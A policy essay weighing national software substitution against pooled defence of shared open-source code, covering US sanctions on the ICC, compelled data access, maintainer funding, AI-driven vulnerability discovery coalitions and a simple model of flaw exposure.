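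On 6 February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, whose judges had issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister. In May the Associated Press, citing court staff, reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider; Nexa (2025), an Italian mailing list on internet policy, reproduced the passage. Germany's Open Source Business Alliance, a trade association, concluded that an American president could by decree shut down any organisation dependent on American technology, according to heise online's *Criminal Court*.

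Microsoft (2025) told Danish media that it had been in touch with the court throughout, and confirmed "the disconnection of its sanctioned official from Microsoft services". It denied ever stopping or suspending its services to the court itself.

That wording leaves open who closed the account. In February 2026 Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, told British MPs that the court had made the decision, according to the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). When one MP put it to him that Microsoft "had to follow" the sanction, he answered "We did", and added that the court can switch its own users on and off. Microsoft later apologised to the committee for an inaccuracy and asked it to correct the record, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*, a summary of an article in The Register. The company then returned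 to its 2025 wording.

Supporters of substitution don't need to settle whether Microsoft or the court's own staff closed the account, because either way an American order took effect inside a court in the Netherlands. Opponents can fairly reply that in 2025 one man lost an account and the court kept its service.

After US sanctions, the International Criminal Court decided to replace Microsoft's software with openDesk, a German open-source suite, according to Scottish Legal News' *ICC to ditch Microsoft following US sanctions*. In September 2026 it decided to give up all systems from companies under American jurisdiction, according to CNews' *Больше никакой Америки* (2026). On 9 October the United States put the whole court on its sanctions list. *‘Piece by piece’: Trump administration vows to dismantle International Criminal Court* (Quell, 2026) reports that American businesses had six months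 to end their ties with the court, with an exception for software. On the same day the US Treasury's sanctions office published a licence for certain dealings in telecommunications and enterprise software (OFAC, *International Criminal Court Designation and General Licenses*, 2026). American firms may keep supplying and maintaining the court's software, and the licence has no end date, according to Sputnik's *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of a Dutch newspaper report. But the Treasury can revoke such a licence at any time, so the court can keep its American software only as long as Washington allows it.

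A local supplier turned out to be no safer. ProcoliX, a Dutch provider of cloud services and secure email, gave up its contracts with the court in September because of the American sanctions, according to CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе* (2026). A European company with American customers, banks or components has its own reasons to obey Washington. Protection comes from being able to keep running and repairing the software after the supplier leaves, which a contract with a domestic firm doesn't guarantee. Reboul's *The Clock Is Ticking* (2026) also urges the Commission to use a legal remedy, the EU's Blocking Statute. The statute forbids companies in the EU to comply with the foreign sanctions it lists, so it could bind a firm like ProcoliX without anyone changing software.

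A supplier can also cut off service without being ordered to. In September 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced that it had disabled some cloud and AI services for Israel's defence ministry, to make sure customers did not use them for mass surveillance of civilians. Many people would applaud the decision, but other defence ministries will notice that a company made it on its own.

Milward's answer to the MPs was largely commercial. He said a company that willingly cut off its customers would not stay in business for long. He also offered a version of Microsoft's cloud that can do some kinds of work while disconnected for a time, and promised to defend government customers in American courts. These measures would soften a cut-off and might be enough for an office that needs a few months to move, but Microsoft would still ultimately have to obey American law.

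AI makes losing access to foreign software more harmful. A ministry that loses its word processor can switch to another, but a cybersecurity agency that loses the best model for finding software flaws may have no equal replacement, while attackers may still have one as good.

### When a foreign state wants to look inside

In June 2025 a French Senate committee asked Anton Carniaux, director of public and legal affairs at Microsoft France, whether he could guarantee under oath that the company would never pass French citizens' data to the American authorities without French consent. He said he could not, but that it had never happened. Europeans have the same concern about China, whose 2017 National Intelligence Law obliges organisations to support the state's intelligence work. In January 2026 China's authorities, out of a similar fear, told companies to stop using American and Israeli security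 software.

Besides using legal compulsion, a government can gain access to foreign customers' data by secretly owning their supplier. From 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines. The company sold to more than 100 governments, including India's, and many of them received machines whose messages the two agencies could read. Although these customers had bought from a neutral country, they could not tell what was inside the machines. The Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF exposed the operation in 2020.

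This is the best evidence for the argument, but it also shows the limits of replacement. A domestic supplier is subject to pressure from domestic intelligence services, which may reassure a defence ministry more than a journalist or an opposition party. Foreign intelligence services also break in through ordinary software flaws. Frontier AI makes that easier, and a service that can find a new flaw in hours has less need to pressure a supplier. AI also makes stolen email more useful, because a model can read a million messages, far more than a team of analysts could.

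The arguments from cut-off and compelled access do not depend on national software having fewer flaws. Even if Microsoft's programs had no flaws and a national suite had hundreds, Microsoft could still have suspended Nayara, and an American court could still order it to hand over a French official's mail. The national suite would be easier to break into, but no foreign government could simply order its maker to switch it off or open it up. Evidence that national code is worse doesn't refute either argument, but it does show how much extra risk of a break-in a government accepts in return for this protection. A government might sensibly accept that risk for a foreign ministry's mail and refuse it for a hospital's patient records.

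### Who maintains the code

Open-source software has no vendor for a government to compel, but a government could put pressure on its maintainers, the people who decide which changes go in. *Hiding in Plain Sight*, published by the US outlet Just Security, discusses this risk in easyjson, a widely used library for handling data in programs written in Go. The library is hosted on the code-sharing site GitHub under an account owned by VK, a Russian technology company whose chief executive the US Treasury sanctioned in 2022. Reviewers found nothing malicious in the code. The concern is that people within reach of the Russian state could change a component that programs all over the world install automatically.

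A contributor to XZ Utils, a compression tool in most Linux distributions, spent about three years earning the right to approve changes and then planted a backdoor, a hidden way into the machine. An engineer noticed it in 2024 because his computer was behaving oddly. Nobody has publicly established who the contributor was or which country they worked for, so there would have been no basis for applying a rule against maintainers from hostile countries.

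Governments not aligned with the United States have a similar fear. In October 2024 the Linux kernel's leaders removed about a dozen Russians from the list of maintainers, citing compliance requirements. A Chinese official could conclude that American sanctions can also determine who maintains the Linux code that Kylin and openEuler are built on.

Just Security recommends that officials examine who controls the components of the most critical military systems, but it warns against splitting up software that the world develops together. A foreign maintainer is a reason to review the code, but not enough reason on its own to replace it. AI strengthens the case for review because a model can check every submitted change, which makes the contributor's nationality matter less. But AI could also help an impostor make plausible, useful contributions for years under several names.

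### A smaller prize

Users of Macs and Linux desktops long argued against Windows on the grounds that criminals write malware for the system most people have. The argument is reasonable but limited. A gang that buys a Windows exploit can use it in every country, while an exploit for a German state's email system works only where people run the same program. Each user of an unusual program therefore escapes some mass attacks, but this doesn't show how much such diversity reduces the total damage.

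National software offers little protection against a spy or saboteur targeting a specific country. India's move of official email to Zoho has made that company's code a better target for intelligence services interested in India. Similarly, in 2017, attackers reached Ukrainian companies through a domestic accounting program.

AI weakens this argument more than any of the others. Now that a model can do a specialist's work in hours, even a regional tax program used by a few thousand officials may be worth the effort of attacking.

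### Ordering one's own fixes

Microsoft stopped issuing free fixes for Windows XP on 8 April 2014, when many Chinese offices still ran it. The British government paid about £5.5 million for another year of fixes. In May, China's central purchasing office barred Windows 8 from new government computers, and the state news agency Xinhua attributed the ban to the end of support for XP. In August, Ni Guangnan, a computer scientist at the Chinese Academy of Engineering who has campaigned for a Chinese operating system for decades, said he hoped domestic systems would replace foreign ones on desktops within one to two years, but twelve years later the replacement is still under way.

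Ni's optimism aside, the complaint about XP was sound. The owner of a program can keep fixing an old version, and can order a repair the day a flaw is found instead of waiting for a vendor's monthly release. But much of what governments call national software doesn't give them this power. India, for example, depends on Zoho for fixes. The argument is stronger for open-source code, which a ministry with its own engineers can repair without anyone's permission.

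AI strengthens the case for substitution because a model can draft a patch in minutes, which lets a small national team maintain more code than it could a few years ago. But the team can fix only the flaws it knows about, and it will probably receive few reports of them from abroad.

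## The case for defending shared software together

Supporters of collective defence include open-source foundations, large software vendors and policy institutes. On 25 June 2026 the Linux Foundation, the American non-profit that hosts the Linux kernel, launched Akrites, a joint effort by technology companies and banks to repair widely used open-source code. The founders argued in an open letter, *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, that banks, telephone networks and utilities run on the same open-source libraries and so have the same undiscovered flaws, which AI can now find in minutes. "No vendor's walls are high enough to make this someone else's problem," they wrote.

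Several founders sell products or services that governments want to replace. Microsoft is the obvious example, and Amazon and Google run two of the three largest cloud services. Red Hat, which IBM owns, sells the kind of Linux server system that openEuler replaces in China. The Linux Foundation sells none of these, but companies fund much of its work.

The arguments for pooling defence count mainly against closed products with few users abroad, and against forks that have stopped exchanging fixes with the original project. They do not support keeping Microsoft products, because Akrites covers open-source code, and Windows and Office are closed. Schleswig-Holstein stayed within collective defence when it replaced Office with the open-source LibreOffice.

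### One fix for every user

Brian Fox co-founded Sonatype, the American company that runs the main public library of Java components. In the launch announcement from the Linux Foundation (2026), he said that thousands of organisations can depend on a single vulnerable component, so one upstream fix can make all of them safer. OpenSSL's maintainers wrote a single fix for Heartbleed. If twenty countries had kept their own forks, twenty teams would have had to check their copies, adapt the fix and test it. Meanwhile, attackers could have used the published fix to look for the same mistake in slower teams' forks.

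Some banks have already tried sharing fixes. The Linux Foundation's *FINOS Announces Intent to Form OSERA* (2026) describes a pilot by Deutsche Bank, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Royal Bank of Canada and TD Bank Group. These banks often run the same old versions of the same components. Moderne, a software company, adapted fixes to old versions of four widely used Java frameworks, and three of the banks confirmed that they could get the repaired versions through their usual systems. The pilot was small, and the announcement gives no figure for the money saved.

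The banks' alliance also plans to keep a public fork when a fix can't go into the original project, and it intends to support each adapted version for only 12 or 24 months. Even committed supporters of pooling need separate versions for a while, but these are open to everyone and many firms share the cost.

A fix helps only the users who install it. The founders of Akrites accept this and intend to measure their success by how many systems receive a fix.

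### Experts, scanning budgets and finders

Searching a program for flaws costs about the same whether ten thousand people use it or a billion. Suppose twenty governments can each afford one thorough AI search of an encryption library. If each has its own library, each library gets one search, and each government benefits only from its own. If they share libraries, they can search twenty different libraries once each, and every government benefits from all twenty searches.

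This saving depends on someone dividing up the work. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, called the kernel's private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers using the same AI tools were reporting the same flaws. OpenSSL's security inbox went from about nine reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70. Many of the new reports are correct, which makes them harder to ignore. The scarce experts are now those who can do triage, which means sorting real flaws from false alarms and duplicates and deciding which to fix first.

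Supporters of pooling also argue that a project can't predict where its next useful report will come from. Heartbleed's finders worked for an American company and a Finnish one. Someone who can't obtain a program, or has no reason to use it, is unlikely to examine it. The number of finders is growing. Cyber Daily's *AI revolution?* (2026) says that the number of flaws reported across GitHub quadrupled between January and March 2026 compared with the previous 90 days, while the number of people reporting them more than doubled. The figures don't show which countries the new finders live in.

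Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for the Go programming language, doubts that outside vulnerability reports are still so valuable. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026), he argues that AI models are now as good as almost any security researcher and that maintainers can run them on their own code. Strangers' reports then contain about as many false alarms as a model's output, and outsiders can help with triage only if the maintainers already trust them.

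If Valsorda is right, a national team with a good model loses less by being cut off from foreign bug finders than the Heartbleed case suggests, but it would still need people who know the code well enough to judge what the model finds. This would weaken the argument that barriers between countries cause bug reports to be lost, and strengthen the argument for sharing experts.

### Why few countries can build everything themselves

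Replacing a program takes much less work than replacing everything it runs on. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), written for two policy institutes, the Brookings Institution in Washington and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) in Brussels, covers the example of AI.

AI can be divided into layers that depend on one another. Minerals, energy and water are at the bottom, followed by chips, networks, data centres, data and models, with applications at the top. Talent and regulation affect every layer.

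Different countries lead in different layers of the technology behind AI. China dominates the refining of critical minerals. Taiwan makes the most advanced chips, using equipment from the Netherlands and Japan. American companies lead in cloud services, and a small number of firms, mostly in the United States and China, train the largest models. Trouble in one layer spreads to the others, so a chip shortage could still delay a country's data centres and models even if it controlled everything except chips.

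Tanner and colleagues conclude that almost no country can control the full stack. They point out that large producers have much lower costs and that much of the research crosses borders. If every country built the missing layers itself, they might all pay for the same work and end up with fragmented supply chains that were no more resilient. They instead propose "managed interdependence", in which a government maps its dependencies layer by layer, reduces the ones it can, buys from several suppliers and insists on products that work together, so that it can change supplier later.

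This is a convincing argument against total independence in AI. Tanner and colleagues rank China as a leader in every layer, though in chips only for its designs, and they find EU countries leading in every layer except chips. The argument applies much less to office software, because word processors and email belong to the applications layer, where the same researchers think most countries can realistically exercise sovereignty. Not all supporters of substitution want total independence, either. Rath and Sharma ask for control only of the software whose loss would do the most damage. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft donate to both institutes, which say that donations do not influence their findings.

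### The coalitions of 2026

In spring 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began giving selected organisations early access to models that were unusually good at finding flaws, Anthropic through Project Glasswing. Akrites's chief technology officer, Christopher Robinson, told the technology news site TFiR that these organisations soon had dozens, hundreds or potentially thousands of findings in open-source code and no common channel for reporting them. Poireault counted at least five joint projects that companies and foundations announced within two months.

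Akrites is the broadest of these efforts. In August, Poireault (2026) reported in *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* that each member supplies one to ten engineers and pays a fee in one of three tiers. A Linux Foundation fund provided the first money. Robinson had already received thousands of reports, about 30% of them duplicates, and planned to open the system to automated reports in September. Francis Perron (2026), who directs the coalition's response team, told a public security mailing list that the team will normally confirm each flaw, remove duplicates and prepare a patch before it discloses anything. If a critical package has no active maintainer, Akrites will act as one.

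Athena's commercial sponsor, Chainguard, sells secured versions of open-source software. Members pool their findings, a shared clearinghouse sorts them, and members write fixes before the flaws become public. InfoQ (2026) reports that Athena intends to send the fixes upstream instead of keeping them in private forks. *The Chainguard Athena coalition already shipped 2,000 patches* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Athena had processed more than 20,000 findings and produced 2,000 patches for 500 projects when it launched in June. Chainguard advertises that its paying customers receive the patches on the day of disclosure.

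*Patching the Commons*, an unsigned comparison based on the organisers' own published claims, also covers Lightwell and Patch the Planet. Lightwell is a subscription service from IBM and Red Hat. In Patch the Planet, OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits repair open-source projects for free. The table adds OSERA, the banks' alliance.

| Project | Who pays | Who does the triage | Who gets fixes first | Home countries of named participants |
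|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightwell | IBM and Red Hat; customers through subscriptions | IBM and Red Hat engineers, with AI | Subscribers | United States |
| Athena | Chainguard and its customers; members contribute work | Shared clearinghouse | Members | Mostly United States; India (LTIMindtree) |
| Patch the Planet | OpenAI and Trail of Bits | The two companies and partners | Everyone at once | United States |
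| Akrites | Members, through fees and engineers; Linux Foundation fund | Shared response team | Everyone at once | Mostly United States; Sweden (Ericsson), Britain (Vodafone) |
| OSERA | Members, through a common fund | Member banks choose priorities together | Members in the pilot | United States, Canada, Germany |

None of the named participants is Chinese, and only Ericsson and Deutsche Bank have their headquarters in the EU. According to *Patching the Commons*, the first four projects include no government or national cyber response team, and none gives open-source maintainers real power over how it runs. The Eclipse Foundation, an open-source organisation based in Brussels, called a pooled effort like Akrites overdue but argued that its governance matters as much as its existence. A European government could accept every argument for pooling and still object that American companies run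 the projects.

The fifth project on Poireault's list, the Open Secure AI Alliance, shows another division. The American chipmaker NVIDIA set it up in July to fix flaws using open technology. Tom's Hardware noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which sell closed models, were absent. The founders include CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, whose security products Beijing reportedly told Chinese firms to stop using.

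Having so many projects could recreate the problem they are meant to solve. The founders of Akrites complain that separate teams used to work on the same flaws and ship conflicting patches. When the Linux Foundation announced OSERA a day later, it warned that the new repair efforts could cause fragmentation and new dependence on particular suppliers.

### Microsoft's proposals of May 2026

Microsoft had called for much of this on 1 May, before the coalitions existed. Its blog post *From capability to responsibility* makes five recommendations, on basic security practice, the release of powerful models, the handling of flaws, faster repair and international cooperation.

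For discovery, the paper recommends that AI developers give trusted defenders access to a powerful model before its wider release, while governments test what the model can do. Developers should also plan how findings will reach whoever is responsible for the code. For disclosure, the paper recommends clear responsibility for triage and repair, priority for flaws that attackers could exploit in practice, and phased publication when private coordination is safer. Governments would pay for maintainers and for extra help when an AI search produces a large number of findings. They would also agree on compatible disclosure rules with other countries and help countries that have few security staff.

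Under phased publication, some people learn of a flaw before others, and Microsoft does not say who would decide who learns first. A ministry outside the trusted group would hear later than an American vendor. Microsoft also lists "trusted cloud environments", which it sells, among the basics of good security.

Paying maintainers is less contentious. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, recommends that Congress fund the open-source community, small businesses and local utilities, and that general-purpose patches be open source. The aim is to strengthen American defences, but users in other countries could install the patches too.

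### What pooling offers a country that fears a cut-off

Supporters of shared software propose contracts, backup systems and agreements between governments to address the risk of being cut off. Tanner and colleagues recommend contractual safeguards for cloud services but concede that these have limits under geopolitical stress. Nayara had paid Microsoft in full and still lost its email. A contract can give a customer compensation or time to move, but a supplier will usually obey its own government's sanctions over a foreign contract.

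A ministry can survive the loss of one cloud provider if it uses several as backups and keeps its files in widely supported formats. But two American providers would have to obey the same American order, so one backup must come from elsewhere or run on open-source software that the ministry can operate itself. A ministry that sets up such a backup has already carried out part of the substitution programme.

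An agreement between governments could limit when either side may order a cut-off, but existing agreements may protect the supplier's country better than the customer's. Microsoft's 2024 partnership with G42, an AI company aligned with the government of the United Arab Emirates, came with an "intergovernmental assurance agreement". Tanner and colleagues find that the Emirates own the infrastructure, while Microsoft operates it and controls many of the security decisions. A treaty also protects only against governments that join it and keep to it. The United States, for example, never ratified the treaty that created the International Criminal Court.

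Open-source code offers the best protection, because users keep the copies they have and can take each new fix when it is published. Outsiders can still lose early warning. A government that isn't told in advance learns of a flaw on the day the fix comes out, as attackers do. The founders of Akrites argue that every additional party that knows of an unrepaired flaw makes a leak more likely, so they have a reason to limit the number of parties they tell. They also promise to help operators of critical infrastructure install fixes before attackers strike, but don't say in which countries.

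## The case for national control over shared open-source code

Under the third position, the state keeps using shared open-source code, but hosts and inspects it, helps pay for it and sends its fixes back. France's digital directorate, the Dutch developers of DAWO and the government of Schleswig-Holstein have each put part of this into practice. Supporters expect that no foreign government will then be able to switch the software off, and that engineers abroad will keep fixing the code.

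### What an open licence gives a state

An open-source licence lets a ministry run software in its own data centre, where an order to an American supplier would not shut the software down. Nayara would have kept its email in July 2025 if it had run its own open-source mail server and had staff who could maintain it.

The right to inspect code helps with the fear of hidden weaknesses. Microsoft lets some governments read its source code, but they can't repair the flaws they find, whereas with open-source code they can do both. However, anyone could have read the code that contained Heartbleed, and for two years nobody reported the mistake. Openness also makes flaws easier to find with AI, as the European Commission acknowledges in its Open Source Strategy.

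If a project's owners stop work or change the terms, a state has the legal right to fork the last open version. Without engineers who know the code, however, it would have a copy that nobody repairs. In March 2024 the American company Redis restricted the licence of its widely used database. Within days, engineers from Amazon, Google, Oracle and other companies had started a fork, Valkey, at the Linux Foundation. They could do this because several of them had already worked on the original and their employers kept paying them.

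In *Considering Open Source Viability for Digital Sovereignty*, Dawn Foster (2026) warned in November that governments may choose open-source software without asking whether it will last. Foster works on ways to measure the health of open-source projects and sells advice on the subject. She worries most about projects controlled by a single company, which can change the licence or stop issuing security updates. The user then has to find another product or take on a fork, which she calls "extremely time consuming and technically challenging". She notes a preference in Europe for projects under neutral foundations, but would still check who leads a project, who contributes and how it handles security.

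Her warning applies to some products that European governments have chosen for reasons of sovereignty. Schleswig-Holstein uses Nextcloud, Open-Xchange and Univention Corporate Server, each developed mainly by a single German company. The state could fork any of them, but it would need to find engineers quickly if one of the companies went bankrupt or a foreign buyer took it over. Hundreds of companies employ people who work on the Linux kernel, so the project would lose much less if one of them withdrew.

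### Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency

The German government has paid maintainers of shared code since October 2022, when it launched the Sovereign Tech Fund. It later turned the fund into a state-owned company, the Sovereign Tech Agency, under its agency for innovation, according to heise online's *More than funding*. The company buys work under public procurement law, so it pays projects for agreed tasks.

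The Sovereign Tech Fund's *Applications Open* lists what the fund pays for. It covers what the fund calls base technologies, including programming libraries, encryption and the tools that install other software, but not prototypes. According to Interoperable Europe, a European Commission website for public administrations, the fund's staff screen applications, agree on the tasks and budget with each project and ask outside experts for a review. A programme manager then checks the work as it arrives.

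The Sovereign Tech Agency's budgets are small. Wikipedia's *Sovereign Tech Agency* lists €13 million for 2022, about €22 million for 2023 and up to €16 million for 2024. Tech.eu's *Chronic underfunding of open source software poses strategic risk* (2025) reported that €23 million went to more than 60 projects in the first two years. *KDE Receives Over €1M from Sovereign Tech Fund for Software Development* (Nestor, 2026) gave a total of €24.6 million in June 2026. That is so close to the earlier figure that it probably leaves out many later contracts. The recipients include the foundation behind the Python programming language, the Eclipse Foundation and KDE, which makes a desktop for Linux.

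Much of the money leaves Germany. In November 2026 the agency committed more than €1 million to Let's Encrypt, according to Newsroom America. This American non-profit service issues the free certificates that browsers use to check a website's identity. It has served 750 million websites, and the German money will help it prepare certificates that quantum computers could not forge.

The agency has also agreed to spend €464,160 on FreeBSD, the operating system with American roots on which Chinese engineers built the first versions of Kylin. *Sovereign Tech Agency commissions additional 464,160 € of FreeBSD Improvements for Enterprise* (Dickison, 2026) lists nine pieces of work to be finished by January 2027. Several directly concern security, including one that should get repaired packages to users faster and another that will extend FreeBSD's software bill of materials so that users can check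 its components against databases of known flaws.

It is hard to say how much such work improves security. For the Sovereign Tech Fund's *Evaluation Report Pilot Phase*, staff interviewed six of the first nine projects, all volunteers, mostly about contracts and their dealings with the fund. The interviews helped the fund improve its procedures, but they could not show whether the software had become harder to attack. *A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding on Open Source* (2024), by researchers who helped design impact measures for the agency, explains part of the difficulty. Money can change why people contribute and upset the balance between volunteers and paid staff, so a project may lose contributors even as it gains code. The number of reported flaws is also a poor measure, since a team newly funded to look for flaws will report more of them.

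Supporters often cite a 2021 study by OpenForum Europe, a Brussels non-profit, and the German research institute Fraunhofer ISI. According to Tech Policy Press' *How the EU's Tech Sovereignty Package Finally Puts Open Source*, its main finding was that each public euro returns four to five euros to the European economy. The estimate supports the spending, but it concerns economic growth and has little bearing on security.

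### What the EU has promised

In the EU's Open Source Strategy, the Commission estimates that "the public and private sectors" will need to find €2 billion over seven years for all the measures it proposes, from training civil servants to helping start-ups. It gives no figure for the Open Source Maintenance Instrument, the part meant for upkeep.

The instrument is also meant to give Europe the capacity to fork projects. Separately, ENISA would help keep copies of the most critical source code and packages, in case a foreign host withdrew them. The European Commission intends to judge the instrument partly by what share of the components on its list of critical dependencies receive support. By that measure, a component with one short contract would count the same as one with three full-time engineers.

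The Commission's record suggests why upkeep needs separate money. It has allocated €800 million to open source under the current EU budget and concedes that this money was not focused on long-term sustainability. Its best-known programme, Next Generation Internet, has paid out about €190 million to more than 1,700 projects since 2018, an average of roughly €110,000 each. That is enough to build something new but would not pay one experienced engineer for more than a year or two.

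Fifty organisations have signed OpenForum Europe's *Public Letter* (2026), which calls for an EU Sovereign Tech Fund modelled on Germany's, with at least €350 million over seven years. That is €50 million a year, less than the €61 million the French state spent on office software licences in 2025. According to Tech.eu, the study behind the proposal acknowledged that the money would not cover the need, and the hope was that it would attract more from industry and national governments.

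Several signatories would benefit, including Nextcloud, Red Hat and the German Linux company SUSE. Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub also signed and helped pay for the OpenForum Europe study. GitHub hosts much of the world's shared code and Microsoft uses a great deal of it, so both have a stake in open source, even though some people see it as a way to escape Microsoft.

The EU and the German agency already finance a pilot of the fund together. The Sovereign Tech Agency's *EU Sovereign Tech Fund Survey* (2026) gave developers until 30 November to name the projects, from anywhere in the world, that matter most to EU countries.

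### More users than maintainers

The Linux Foundation's annual survey of open source in Europe, published in October 2026, found that 94% of European organisations consider digital sovereignty important to their technology strategy, but many only take and install open-source software, according to Sanders (2026) in *Europa*. Thierry Carrez, who runs the foundation's European arm, said that using open source does not by itself give control over the technology. Of the organisations surveyed, 31% have no formal rules for managing open-source software. The foundation has an interest in recruiting more participants, though not all of its figures support its case.

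European developers make almost 40% of the contributions to infrastructure projects such as Kubernetes, which runs programs across many servers, but they have less say in the direction of such projects. At the Agentic AI Foundation, set up in late 2025 to agree standards for AI agents, American technology companies dominate the top tier of membership, and the only European members in the tier below are SUSE and the Swedish firm Ericsson.

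The Commission sees the same imbalance in code. In its Open Source Strategy, it says that Europe's contribution to basic components is sizeable but uneven, and often not matched by long-term maintenance. Its example is version 6.15 of the Linux kernel, to which the German companies SUSE and Linutronix contributed 3.8% and 2.0% of the changes. These figures slightly overstate European control, because the American chipmaker Intel bought Linutronix in 2022.

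Maintainers have to answer security reports for years after a contributor may have added a feature and moved on, so employers need to give someone time for this work. In another Linux Foundation survey, cited by Foster, 49% of European organisations had never had an office to manage their use of open source, compared with 37% in the Americas and 36% in Asia and the Pacific. The EU wants at least 30 million people to be using open-source collaboration and messaging tools by 2030, as FSFE notes, but has set no comparable target for maintainers.

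### When a public fork stays close to the original

The cost of keeping a national version up to date depends on how much it differs from the original, how often the original changes and whether anyone is responsible for keeping up with those changes.

FreeBSD's developers maintain their own set of changes to OpenJDK, the main open-source version of Java, so that it will run on FreeBSD. One of the nine German contracts pays to move FreeBSD support into OpenJDK itself, which would reduce their reliance on the separate set. OpenJDK's developers would then see when a new version broke something on FreeBSD. The Austrian army similarly contributed its new features to LibreOffice.

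National requirements make it harder for everyone to use the same code. OpenSSL's maintainers accepted China's encryption standards in 2018, so users who need those standards can run the ordinary version. But the Chinese payments company Ant Group maintains a fork of OpenSSL, Tongsuo, which adds a Chinese variant of the protocol that secures web connections. Maintainers in other countries have no duty to accept a feature that only one government wants, since they would have to maintain it for years.

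A public fork is therefore most likely to stay close to the original project when the government changes only settings and appearance, offers all other changes to the original project, and pays people to merge each new release. DAWO's desktop and openDesk mostly combine existing programs in this way. Huawei's openGauss, built on a version of PostgreSQL that no longer receives fixes, shows how far a fork can drift when its owners develop the core themselves. Paying engineers who already work on the original project keeps the fork small and gives the state the people it would need if it ever had to maintain a larger one.

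### Letting other countries pay

States pay no licence fee for open-source code, so they can use it without contributing to its upkeep. Suppose ten states depend on the same library, keeping it safe costs €1 million a year, and each state gains €300,000 a year from it. Together they gain €3 million, but no state would gain by paying the full cost alone. If each paid €100,000, all would be better off, but each would gain more if the other nine covered the cost.

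A large country may pay anyway, because a €1 million contract can cost less than its own hospitals, banks and ministries would lose without the work. That may be why Germany pays, but its willingness to do so also gives smaller countries a reason to wait.

A state whose engineers help maintain a library has people who can assess a vulnerability report, write a fix or take over the code, while countries that only download it must find such people after something goes wrong. This benefit is smaller when the money goes abroad. Germany's payment to Let's Encrypt improves a service that German websites use, but most of the knowledge stays with engineers at an American organisation. Paying whoever knows the code best is usually the quickest way to make it safer, but a government that also wants to be able to fork the code has to pay for some engineers at home.

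France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands set up a consortium for shared software, the Digital Commons EDIC, in October 2025. Members pool money and staff, according to the Sovereign Tech Agency (2025), and the consortium can sign contracts and own assets. Countries that stay out can still use the results without contributing. Funding from the EU budget solves this problem within the EU, since every member state pays into the budget, but it does not oblige India, China or the United States to contribute.

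Governments could also use purchasing rules to favour companies that contribute to the open-source projects they depend on. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, asked the Commission to do this, but the strategy includes no such incentive. A supplier that builds a ministry's system from open-source parts without contributing to them can therefore still underbid a rival that pays maintainers.

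## Does splitting shared software into national versions help attackers or defenders?

Sharing software lets many countries search the same code for flaws, while separate programs limit how many countries one flaw exposes. Which effect is larger depends on how many flaws each party finds, how much their finds overlap and how many get fixed. The simple model below illustrates this with invented numbers, chosen for easy arithmetic.

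### Ten countries and a thousand flaws

Suppose a program contains 1,000 flaws, all equally hard to find. Ten countries and one attacker search it independently, and each finds 10% of them. Whenever a country finds a flaw, everyone who runs that program gets the fix.

If the ten countries share the program, the attacker finds 100 flaws but can use only those that all ten countries missed. Each country misses 90% of the flaws, so the chance that all ten miss a particular one is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. That leaves the attacker with about 35 usable flaws, each of which works in all ten countries.

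If each country instead has its own program, again with 1,000 flaws, an attacker targeting one country finds 100 flaws in its program. Only that country's engineers have been looking for them, so 90 remain usable. An attacker willing to break in anywhere might divide the same effort among the ten programs. A tenth of the effort finds about 1% of the flaws in each, which leaves about 9 usable flaws per country.

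Many national versions fit neither case, because they began as copies of the same code. Huawei's openGauss, for example, inherited whatever flaws PostgreSQL 9.2 had. If ten countries keep forks of one program and do not exchange fixes, an attacker needs to search for flaws only once. If each country has found and fixed only 10% of the flaws, about 90 of every 100 the attacker finds will work in any given country.

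| Arrangement | Usable flaws per country if each party finds 10% | Usable flaws per country if each party finds 50% | Countries exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared program | 35 | 0.5 | All ten |
| Ten separate programs, attacker picks one country | 90 | 250 | One |
| Ten separate programs, attacker divides the effort | 9 | 33 | All ten |
| Ten forks that do not exchange fixes | 90 | 250 | All ten |

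Splitting shared software into national versions helps defend against a criminal gang that spreads a fixed budget over many targets, as long as each search finds few flaws. If each search finds 10% of the flaws, splitting cuts the number the gang can use in each country from 35 to 9. If each search finds 50%, the ten countries together find nearly all the flaws in shared software, and splitting raises the number the gang can use from 0.5 to 33. Shared and split software are equally safe against such a gang when each search finds about 22% of the flaws.

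Splitting always leaves defenders worse off against an attacker who picks one country. The attacker's skill does not affect this comparison, because an attacker who finds twice as many flaws has twice as many left whether or not the software is split. Cheap AI could also remove the gang's budget limit, allowing it to search all ten programs thoroughly and hold 90 flaws in each.

Sharing software protects countries only if enough of them search it for flaws. If two of the ten examine the shared program and the rest wait for the results, the attacker keeps 81 usable flaws, nearly as many as it would have against a country working alone.

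### Monoculture and the worst day

The model counts flaws, but a government may worry more about a single attack that stops everything at once. Security specialists call a group of machines that all run the same code a software monoculture, by analogy with farming. Geer, in *Monoculture on the Back of the Envelope*, traces this use of the word to the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest in 1997.

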